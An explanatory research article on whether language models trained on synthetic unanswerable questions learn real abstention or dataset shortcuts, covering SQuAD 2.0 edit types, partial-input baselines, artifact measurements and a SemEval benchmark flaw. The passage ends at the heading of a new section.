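# Do models trained on synthetic unanswerable questions learn shortcuts or learn what they cannot answer?

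## What are synthetic unanswerable questions, and what would a shortcut be?

An unanswerable question is one with no correct answer given the information stated in it, the passage supplied with it, or what anyone currently knows. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often answer such questions anyway, fluently and wrongly. Developers would rather have them abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer is missing or unknown. (Refusing a dangerous request is a different behaviour.)

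A common way to teach abstention is to train a model on answerable questions mixed with synthetic unanswerable ones. A person, a rule or another model creates the unanswerable questions deliberately, usually by editing an answerable question or changing its passage. Editing leaves patterns in the data. If many of the edited questions contain the word "never" and few of the originals do, a model can score well by labeling questions with "never" as unanswerable, without checking whether the passage contains the answer. An annotation artifact is a pattern of this kind, which comes from how people built the dataset and predicts the label but isn't what the task is meant to test. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a pattern and fails where the pattern is absent.

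### The ways a question can lack an answer

Suppose a paragraph reports that scientists traced the Black Death to a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis*, and the question is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The question is sound and has an answer, but the paragraph does not contain it. The question would be answerable with a paragraph that did.

Adding a paragraph of text doesn't make an underspecified question answerable, because the question itself leaves out a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for abstention, includes an example in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given, so a good response would be to ask for it.

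Other questions rest on a false premise. "What Harry Potter movie came out in 2008" assumes that one did, but none did, because the studio moved the sixth film to 2009. The useful response here is to correct the asker.

There are also questions nobody can answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset that contains them. Its unanswerable questions include scientific disputes such as the origin of the universe, speculation about the next 50 years, matters of taste, and philosophy.

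In all of these cases, the problem lies in the question, its passage or the state of human knowledge, so it is the same for every model. But what a model itself doesn't know varies from model to model. Its knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) retells an old example attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. One person asks another whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. The other has no idea, and the first says "Think harder." The question surely has an answer, but the second person doesn't know it and somehow knows that thinking will not help.

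Measurements suggest that a defective question and a model's own lack of ability should be treated as separate cases, though people who write about "models that know what they don't know" often treat them as one. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to say which of the two problems they faced. They scored each kind of recognition with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 at recognising defective questions and 4.0 at recognising its own limits. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. Part of the gap between the two kinds of recognition may come from the test, because the defective questions came from SelfAware and the answerable ones from quite different datasets, so the two groups read differently.

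Still, other work points the same way. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured how confident five models were in their answers to SelfAware questions. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. So training a model to recognize unanswerable questions need not teach it to recognize the limits of its own knowledge, or the reverse.

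The categories overlap, and people disagree about how to classify questions. Davis holds that nearly all the edits in SQuAD 2.0, the best-known synthetic dataset, produce false premises. That description fits a question about what caused the rainforests' decline when the passage describes their spread, but it fits "Who discovered Y. pestis?" poorly, because somebody did discover it.

### How people make them

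SQuAD 2.0 set the pattern. The original SQuAD was a reading test in which a Wikipedia paragraph contained the answer to every question, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that looked most likely. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Crowdworkers wrote up to five per paragraph. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, shortly after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", which a careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

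The workers also saw existing answerable questions for each paragraph, as inspiration. This kept the new questions similar to the old ones, as intended, but it also encouraged workers to take an old question and change a word.

A program can do the same without the workers. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, start from an answerable question such as "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?" One routine replaces a word with its antonym, giving "What are the only foreign mammals found in Bermuda?" If several antonym versions are possible, it keeps the one that a small language model scores as most natural. The other routine replaces a name with another of the same type from the same passage, such as "Bermuda" with "the United States". Sometimes the new question is still answerable. "Chopin's father married who?"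 becomes "Chopin's mother married who?", which the passage also answers.

Mathematics allows a cleaner operation. Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, generates word problems from a tree in which each node is the price of some food and each link is a sentence relating two prices. In one of them:

- A burger costs 14 dollars.
- Three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, so an egg costs 8 dollars.
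- A BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three scrambled eggs, so it costs 11 dollars.
- Three pies cost 12 dollars less than three burgers, which has no bearing on the sandwich.

The question is how much the sandwich costs. To make it unanswerable, the program deletes the sentence linking eggs to burgers. That leaves only one equation with two unknowns for the sandwich, so its price can't be determined.

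Another method keeps the question and changes the text that comes with it. Earlier researchers paired SQuAD questions with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen for its overlap in vocabulary. For example, the Bermuda question could be paired with a paragraph on the island's banks. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the substitute paragraphs often had little to do with the question, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) describes a more targeted variant, MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Its makers removed the paragraphs that support some of those steps.

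Finally, a language model can do the rewriting. Early attempts with neural text generators were rough. Gautam and colleagues show two rewrites of their Bermuda question. One system returned it nearly unchanged and still answerable, and the other produced "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?", which is unanswerable mainly because it is ungrammatical. Later researchers prompted GPT-4 to remove a necessary condition from a mathematics problem and had people check the result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) lists the five kinds of edit used in the Synthetic Unanswerable Math dataset, which range from deleting key information to deleting the question itself.

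### A few edits do most of the work

Crowdworkers are free to invent any unanswerable question they like, but they mostly did not use that freedom. In *SQuAD2-CR*, Lee, Hwang and Cho (2020) had annotators label why each of 16,403 SQuAD 2.0 questions lacks an answer. The table combines their training and development questions.

| Type | Example | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | "What did the UGSS release?" (the passage has USGS) | 6,940 | 42.3% |
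| Antonym | Asks how many subscribers BSkyB lost (the passage gives how many it gained) | 3,411 | 20.8% |
| Negation | "Which entity did not develop the principles of European Union law?" | 2,366 | 14.4% |
| Number swap | Asks about a rise from 100 to 1,000 Gbit/s (the passage has 10 to 100) | 1,896 | 11.6% |
| No information | "What is the Victoria state color?" | 1,216 | 7.4% |
| Mutual exclusion | "What gene converts calcitriol into calcidiol?" (the passage has the reverse) | 574 | 3.5% |

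Four types account for 14,613 of the questions, or 89%: swapping an entity, swapping a number, using an antonym, and adding or removing a negation. *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset*, the page that accompanies the data, also gives a program's labels for the remaining 33,040 questions, and the same four types make up 83% of those.

That is much more than Rajpurkar and colleagues found. In their sample of 100 questions from the development set, these edits made up 50%, and another 28% were questions that the paragraph did not address. Chance explains some of the difference, because the sample is small, but not all of it, since Lee and colleagues' figure for the development set is still 80%. Lee and colleagues' method may have raised their figure. Where possible, they showed annotators which words differed between a question and an answerable one with the same answer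 phrase, and someone looking at a highlighted word will tend to call it a swap. The true share is uncertain, but even the lower figure means three or four simple operations produced half the dataset.

A person who wanted to learn about European law would be unlikely to ask which entity did *not* develop it, as the question in the negation example does. The edit makes the question odd, and a model can learn to detect that oddness.

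### Questions from people who wanted to know

A naturally unanswerable question is one that someone asked because they wanted the answer, but whose answer is not in the source or does not exist. Most of the examples come from two datasets.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) matched real Google searches of eight words or more with a Wikipedia page from the top five results. Annotators marked no answer for 51% of the questions. They judged 14% to be bad questions before seeing the page and found no suitable answer on the page for another 37%. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) covered 11 languages. People read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question they really wanted answered, however loosely related. Someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. A Google search was then used to find an article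 for each question, and between 46% and 82% of the questions had no answer in the article.

The askers in both cases had not seen the answer. They could not borrow its wording, and nobody was trying to trick anybody. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined 450 unanswerable items from Natural Questions to find out what had gone wrong:

- In 51% the question was fine, but no single paragraph on the page answered it.
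- In 38% the query was too vague or malformed to have one answer, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album".
- In 8% the page did contain an answer, and the annotators had missed it.
- In 3% the question had a false premise.

Almost none of these natural questions resemble the kind made by swapping a name or inserting a "not". The most common natural failure is a reasonable question paired with the wrong page, followed by a sloppy query. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 has mostly practised on other kinds of unanswerable question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that people who set out to write unanswerable questions can only produce ones that are recognisable "with little reasoning", but they do not test this in that paper. Natural questions contain giveaways too, since a partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only the question and not the page, does better than chance on them.

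### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training data, so testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which one the network had learned.

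The same thing can happen with abstention. In an invented example, a dataset holds 1,000 edited unanswerable questions, 60% of which contain a negation, and 1,000 answerable questions, 10% of which do. A model abstains whenever it sees a negation and otherwise tries to answer. It makes the right choice on 600 of the unanswerable questions and 900 of the answerable ones, or 75% of the 2,000. It would score 75% again on new questions made the same way, and its developers might conclude that it had learned something about missing information.

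If this model then receives 1,000 unanswerable and 1,000 answerable questions from real users, and 8% of each group contain a negation, it correctly abstains on 80 unanswerable questions and correctly attempts 920 answerable ones. Its accuracy is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%, the same as a coin toss. It abstains on 8% of the unanswerable questions and 8% of the answerable ones. Abstaining on a question that the model could have answered is called a false abstention.

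In the toy case the cause of the drop is obvious, because the rule is known. With a real model it isn't. A model might do worse on natural questions because it relied on a cue, or because whole Wikipedia pages are harder to search than single paragraphs. So a drop in score is a reason for suspicion, and the definition of a shortcut has to be about what the model responds to. A model uses a shortcut when its abstention depends on a cue even while the presence of the needed information stays fixed. Write $I$ for whether the information is present and $C$ for whether the cue is. The model relies on the cue if, for some fixed value $i$,

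$$P(\text{abstain} \mid I=i,\ \text{set } C=1) \neq P(\text{abstain} \mid I=i,\ \text{set } C=0).$$

"Set" means that an experimenter changes the cue and nothing else that matters. This is a version of the requirement for a sound predictor in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). If $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been with the irrelevant factor set to $z$, then the prediction $f(X(z))$ should equal $f(X(z'))$ for every other setting $z'$. Reliance comes in degrees, so a model may check the passage and still rely slightly on the word "not".

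Adding "not" to a question usually changes the information needed to answer it, so keeping that information fixed takes some care. Suppose a passage says a museum is open every day except Monday. "On which day is the museum closed?" and "On which day is the museum not open?" need the same fact, which the passage supplies. A model that answers the first but abstains on the second is reacting to the negation.

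*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Another definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries during training, but none in deployment. This works in many settings but is hard to apply to unanswerable questions. If the label depends only on whether the passage contains the needed information, then a negation adds nothing once you know that, even in training. The definition would not count the negation as spurious, yet a model could still prefer it, because spotting a word is easier than checking a passage.

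A model may or may not exploit an artifact in its training data, so we can't tell what it has learned just by counting negations in that data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports tests on MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two model architectures both exploited six of the patterns in the data, but three more patterns, all associated with the label "contradiction", influenced only one of the architectures, an older model called BERT.

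### Why anyone uses synthetic questions

Researchers use synthetic unanswerable questions mostly because they take little money or effort to make. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid workers $10.50 an hour and asked them to spend seven minutes on a paragraph, or about $1.23 for up to five questions. Gautam and colleagues' swaps need no training and fewer than 150 lines of code, and TreeCut can produce unlimited problems. Waiting for unanswerable questions to turn up can be slow. For NewsQA, an earlier dataset, people wrote questions from a summary of a news article, and only 9.5% turned out to be unanswerable from the full text.

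The labels are also clearer, though how much clearer depends on the method. TreeCut's labels follow from algebra, so people will not disagree about whether the price of a sandwich can be worked out when one equation is missing. In SQuAD 2.0, 7% of the sampled "unanswerable" questions had an answer, and Gautam and colleagues put the noise in their swaps at around 20%. In Natural Questions, people can easily disagree about whether a long page answers a vague query. The comparable figure there is 8%, which Asai and Choi found even among questions that every annotator had agreed had no answer.

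The best reason to use synthetic questions is that researchers can make matched pairs, in which an answerable and an unanswerable question differ only in what makes one of them unanswerable. Search logs almost never contain such pairs. TreeCut generates them, so a researcher can test whether a model's behaviour changes when the missing information is the only difference.

Even so, a matched pair can carry an artifact. Every complete TreeCut problem has as many price statements as foods. Every cut problem has one statement fewer, and the missing statement always comes from the chain leading to the food in question. A model could therefore tell the two kinds apart perfectly by counting statements and foods, without working out which prices are needed to answer the question. One way to test for this shortcut is to add a sentence to the burger problem that prices a salad relative to a pie, then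 delete the sentence that links pies to burgers. The problem then has one statement fewer than it has foods, but the sandwich still costs 11 dollars, so a model that relies on counting would wrongly call the problem unanswerable.

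## How much does the question alone give away?

TreeCut's rules imply that its unanswerable problems are one statement short. Crowdworkers and people typing into Google don't follow written rules, so the patterns in their questions are harder to predict. Researchers usually look for such patterns with partial-input baselines, such as a classifier that sees the question but not the passage. If it can still tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, the questions themselves contain clues.

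### The test started with pairs of sentences

The method comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The best-known dataset for the task, SNLI, contains 570,000 pairs. For each premise, which was a photo caption, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral one was that she sold the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

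A hypothesis on its own should reveal little about its label, because the label describes a relation between two sentences. Two groups checked this in 2018 by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, later wrote the procedure down in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis.
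2. Delete the rest from every training and test example, leaving the labels as they were.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test set.

The score to beat is that of a program that always guesses the most common label.

The third step is easy to skip, but skipping it changes what the test measures. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT on complete SQuAD 2.0 examples, then deleted the questions from the test set only. The model kept 65% of its score, which fell from 75.6 to 49.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. About half the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score about 50. BERT may have abstained when it saw no question, so its score doesn't show whether the questions contain cues.

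In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text, to label hypotheses without their premises. On SNLI it labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws its premises from many genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

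To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}.$$

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" measured the association between each word and class with pointwise mutual information, which is zero when a word appears in a class as often as chance predicts and grows as the word concentrates there. The paper added 100 to each raw count so that a rare word couldn't top the list by luck. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, "animal" and "outdoors" to entailment, and "tall" and "because" to neutral.

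Most of these have an obvious explanation. Someone who must contradict a caption in a few seconds can say that the person in it is asleep, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is another contradiction word, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Some of the habits may come from the dataset makers' instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

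Length was a cue as well, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network in place of fastText. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. They used a simpler measure of how much a word gives away, which was the fraction of its appearances that carry a given label. "Nobody" appeared in 52 of the hypotheses they counted, and all 52 were contradictions.

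One of their datasets had almost no giveaway words, but its sentences still gave away the labels. A program had made the non-entailed sentences by replacing a word with one that people had judged to have a different meaning, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations." The classifier appeared to pick up on the bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 sentences that it had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second. Automatically rewriting questions carries the same risk, since a model can easily recognise a garbled question without reading the passage.

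### The problem did not go away

Multiple-choice tests for current language models have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices without seeing the question. On MMLU, which uses questions from human exams, the model scored 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two choices per question, it scored 83%. TruthfulQA's makers released that version because people had found a way to beat the first without reading the questions.

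Answer choices written by a language model seem to give away more. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four choices to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones, and the blind classifier scored 41% on it, where guessing gives 10%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports a similar result for inference data. Classifiers trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same patterns as the crowdworkers', but more consistently. This matters for abstention because developers now often use language models to write unanswerable questions.

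### What questions reveal about answerability

Asai and Choi ran the test on unanswerable questions by training a BERT classifier on questions alone and comparing it with question-answering systems that also saw the page or paragraph. The table gives the percentage of questions each model correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the question-only classifier's gain over the majority guess as a share of the full system's gain.

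| Dataset | Majority guess | Question only | Question and text | Question-only share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 | 58% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 | 57% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 | 29% |

The question alone adds 12 to 14 points on every dataset. SQuAD 2.0 doesn't stand out in the third column, as it would if synthetic questions were full of giveaways and natural ones had none. It does stand out in the last column, which shows that the question accounts for less on SQuAD 2.0 than on any other dataset.

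The shares in that column are rough because they depend on how good each full system was, and the TyDi QA system was a fairly basic baseline. Individual human annotators matched the majority label on TyDi QA 94.0% of the time. Using that figure in place of the full system's score lowers the question-only share to 34%. The same calculation for Natural Questions, where annotators reached 85.6%, gives 52%. "About half" is therefore a reasonable estimate for Natural Questions but too high for TyDi QA.

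The 63.0% figure for SQuAD 2.0 may instead understate how much the wording gives away, unless Asai and Choi corrected for a difference between the training and test sets. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, but half of the test questions are, so a classifier that learned from the training set would lean towards "answerable".

SQuAD 2.0 contains strong cue words. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of its questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable, which they call an annotation artifact. But a reliable cue can still add little to overall accuracy if few questions contain it. Lee and colleagues found that negation accounts for about 14% of the unanswerable questions. Abstaining on exactly those questions would raise accuracy on a balanced test only from 50% to 57%.

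The most common edit, swapping a name, often produces a question that looks normal on its own. For example, "What did the UGSS release?" looks wrong only once you see that the paragraph discusses the USGS. Asai and Choi suspect that the crowdworkers succeeded in making their unanswerable questions resemble the answerable ones, and the numbers are consistent with this.

The system gains the other 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 only when it is given the paragraph. Some of that gain presumably comes from checking whether the paragraph contains the answer, which is the task, but some may come from shallower comparisons, such as noticing that a name in the question doesn't occur in the text. The question-only test can't separate the two, but it suggests that any large artifact in SQuAD 2.0 lies mostly in how the question and the paragraph relate.

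Kwiatkowski and colleagues complain that deliberately unanswerable questions can be recognised with little reasoning. They may be right, since 94.1% is a very high score, but the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain why they are so easy.

### Some cues are good reasons to abstain

A question-only classifier that beats chance isn't necessarily cheating. Some questions are defective as they stand, and a person could see that without opening the page. To find out what made certain questions easy, Asai and Choi read 50 examples from Natural Questions that the question-only classifier and the full system had both got right:

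- 32% were too vague or were not valid questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language".
- 13% contained a telltale phrase, as in "which of the following would result in an snp?"
- 14% wanted a list or a maximum, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world".

One way to sort unanswerable questions is by whether they would still lack an answer if paired with the best available source. Vague questions would, because no source can show what a garbled query means, so abstaining or asking for clarification is right whatever source the model is given.

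The phrase "which of the following" is also a valid sign that a question can't be answered, as long as the options are missing. If a model still abstained when the user included the options, it would be using the phrase as a shortcut.

The list questions are different, since somebody has surely published a list of air defence systems. Annotators tended to mark these questions unanswerable because the answer had to be in a single paragraph, and lists rarely are. A model that learned to abstain on "top 10" would have learned something about how Natural Questions was built, and it would wrongly abstain when given a source that contained the answer.

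Asai and Choi also broke down the errors by the reason a question had no answer. The question-only classifier missed 8.5% of the invalid questions and the full system missed 7.2%, so reading the page barely helped. It helped much more with false-premise questions, of which the classifier missed 42.8% and the full system 14.3%, though the sample included only 14 such questions.

The classifier did surprisingly well on ordinary factual questions that Google had matched with the wrong page. It called about 66% of them unanswerable, even though nothing was wrong with the questions and it couldn't see the page. Its overall accuracy, combined with its accuracy on this sample, implies that it wrongly flagged only around 31% of answerable questions, so the 66% isn't explained by a tendency to call most questions unanswerable.

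The classifier may have learned which sorts of facts Wikipedia leaves out. One of the questions in this group was "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd", and Wikipedia doesn't always record such details. When Asai and Choi searched for the missing answers themselves, they found about three-quarters of them outside Wikipedia. Knowing what Wikipedia leaves out is real knowledge, and it would help a system that could only search Wikipedia, but it would be a shortcut in a system that searches the whole web.

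Poliak and colleagues found a similar case in an inference dataset. Without any premise, their classifier could correctly label "Experts were sentient" as probably true and "The campaign was sentient" as false. They said researchers should know about this so they can pick out the examples that do need the premise, though they did not exactly count it as a mistake.

The subject of a question can also mislead when the aim is to predict whether a particular model will answer correctly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a model may get nearly everything right in one field and nearly everything wrong in another. A predictor can then do well by recognising the field alone, which could be mistaken for detecting the limits of the model's knowledge. The researchers propose a measure, AQE, of how much of a predictor's success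 could come from the question alone.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tries to separate reasoning from the use of accidental cues. It gives a model only the choices and has it pick one, explain why, and then guess the missing question. When the model picks the right answer, it probably worked out what was being asked if its guess is close to the real question, but an accidental cue is more likely if it has no idea of the question. A version for answerability might show a model only the question and have it name what is missing. The model could reasonably reply "the options" to the "snp" question, but it would usually have nothing to name for a SQuAD 2.0 question containing "never".

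### A low score does not clear a dataset

The 63% on SQuAD 2.0 does not show that the dataset is nearly free of shortcuts, and Feng and colleagues built two datasets that illustrate why. In the simpler one, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because it gets the same sentence with three different labels, but a model that also sees the premise can read the label there.

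A classifier that saw only the premise would detect that trick, so they made a second dataset with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. When the hypothesis contains code word B, the label is entailment if the premise contains A, contradiction if it contains C, and neutral if it contains E. The two words together determine the label, but neither helps predict it alone, so the data would look fine when tested with premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines.

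Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI, a real dataset with no planted code words. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had looked too hard to guess. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". A person couldn't tell from "camera" whether the boy is crying, but in the training data, children in captions that end in "camera" tend to be smiling at it, and the matching hypotheses about crying are contradictions.

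One such cue for unanswerable questions would be the number of words the question shares with the passage. Sen and Saffari counted these shared words for each question and tested five BERT models, each trained on a different dataset. More of the models recognised an unanswerable question when the overlap was low, and more of them answered an answerable question correctly when it was high. Overlap is a reasonable cue, because a passage that shares no words with a question usually doesn't answer it. But it fails on unanswerable questions that borrow the passage's wording, and SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers wrote many of these. A question-only classifier can't detect reliance on overlap, because it doesn't see the passage.

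The result also depends on how strong the classifier is. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when they prompted it with only the answer choices, and 41% after they trained it on them. Other researchers had tried to clean up the HellaSwag test by creating GoldenSwag, a subset of questions that models struggled to answer from the choices alone. GoldenSwag looked better when models were prompted this way, but a classifier trained on the choices alone scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. A score from one baseline is therefore a lower limit on what the hidden-input test could detect.

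Researchers can also design a dataset so that a question-only baseline fails. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses language puzzles that come with a set of worked examples, and makes each puzzle unsolvable by deleting one example. The question stays the same in both versions, so a classifier that sees only the question can't do better than chance. This is a much tighter comparison than most benchmarks offer, but the context is one example shorter in every unsolvable puzzle, which could still reveal which puzzles are unsolvable.

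### A high score does not convict a model

Conversely, a model trained on data that contains a cue does not necessarily use it. Gururangan and colleagues came close to assuming that it does. They split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and wrong (hard), then tested full models on both. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The drop is consistent with that, but the hard examples could also be harder for other reasons.

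Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models rely on cues in one part of the input. They started with examples whose labels a simple or partial-input model had guessed correctly, so the cues were probably there. They kept the sentence containing the cue and rewrote its context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, which makes the hypothesis false, and the new premise has an ox carrying her through the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still give the old label and get every rewritten example wrong.

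They made 600 changed examples, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset about evidence that strengthens or weakens a claim. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, had been trained on the ordinary data, artifacts included. It gave the new correct label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change. A bag-of-words model that also saw the full input scored only 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the other, so RoBERTa wasn't relying on individual words alone.

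On the remaining kind of change, from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa scored 42%. This is a large exception, not far above guessing among three labels, and Srikanth and Rudinger say little about it. They do accept that in some examples the cue overrode the context. They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score shows only that a model might be ignoring the context.

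The same caution applies to the last column of the answerability table. On Natural Questions, the classifier got 58% of the full system's gain from the question alone. The full system may not have got that share of its gain the same way, because it might have reached the same verdicts by reading the page. An experiment like Srikanth and Rudinger's could test this. Researchers would take unanswerable questions that the question-only classifier recognised and pair them, unchanged, with passages that contain the answers. A system that still abstained would be relying on the wording.

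### Ninety-seven empty passages

A question-only test also misses any cue that appears only in the passage, however obvious. A 2026 task in SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, gave systems a conversation and reference passages and had them answer the last question. The task built on *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations in which 28% of the questions have no answer or only a partial one, up from 15% in its predecessor.

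The team that came first out of 26 reported a serious flaw in the test (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026, *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*). Of the 507 questions, 97 were unanswerable, and all 97 came with no passages. Their system therefore replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passage field was empty, and got a perfect score on all 97. A search engine in real use nearly always returns something, so an unanswerable question would normally come with passages that are related but don't help.

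These 97 questions made up 23% of the 429 counted in the official score, which left out 78 underspecified ones. So about 0.23 of the team's total of 0.78 came from checking whether a field was blank. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes another entry in the same contest that placed 23rd of 26, and attributes this mainly to having no explicit way of handling unanswerable questions.

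Bondarenko and colleagues deny that the empty passages explain most of their success. They point out that their combination of seven models scored 0.785 on answerable questions alone, while the best single model scored 0.782. The difference is very small, and the comparison is only between their system and its own components, so we can't tell from it where they would have finished if the unanswerable questions had come with passages.

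The team also ran three models on the 97 questions without the rule. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79.4% of them, the team's own small model on 54%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 23.7%, often making up an answer instead. The instructions for all three included a sample conversation in which the assistant declined to answer because there were no passages. The lack of passages was a perfect cue to abstain, but Qwen mostly failed to use it even with this example. Srikanth and Rudinger's point holds here too, although in this case ignoring the cue was a mistake.

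Those models had not trained on a large set of examples in which an empty passage always meant "unanswerable". In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training on probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether a passage contained the answer. They trained one set of probes on unanswerable questions with their original passages and another on the same questions with the passages deleted, then tested both on new questions with real passages.

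They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. On SQuAD 2.0, deleting the training passages lowered AUROC from 0.947 to 0.923 for probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0.934 to 0.904 for probes on Gemma-2-9B-it. Despite this drop, probes trained without unhelpful passages could still usually recognise them. Testing on empty passages would have hidden the difference, because scores on them were nearly perfect whichever layer of the model the probes read.

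Zhang and colleagues caution that the probes that did better with the original passages may not have learned whether a text answers a question, because deleting a passage changes both the content and the length of the input. On their second dataset, RepLiQA, whose documents are fictional, they also trained a classifier using only the word counts of the question and the passage. It too did better when the unanswerable training questions kept their passages.

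## Do models trained on SQuAD 2.0 notice missing answers or react to wording?

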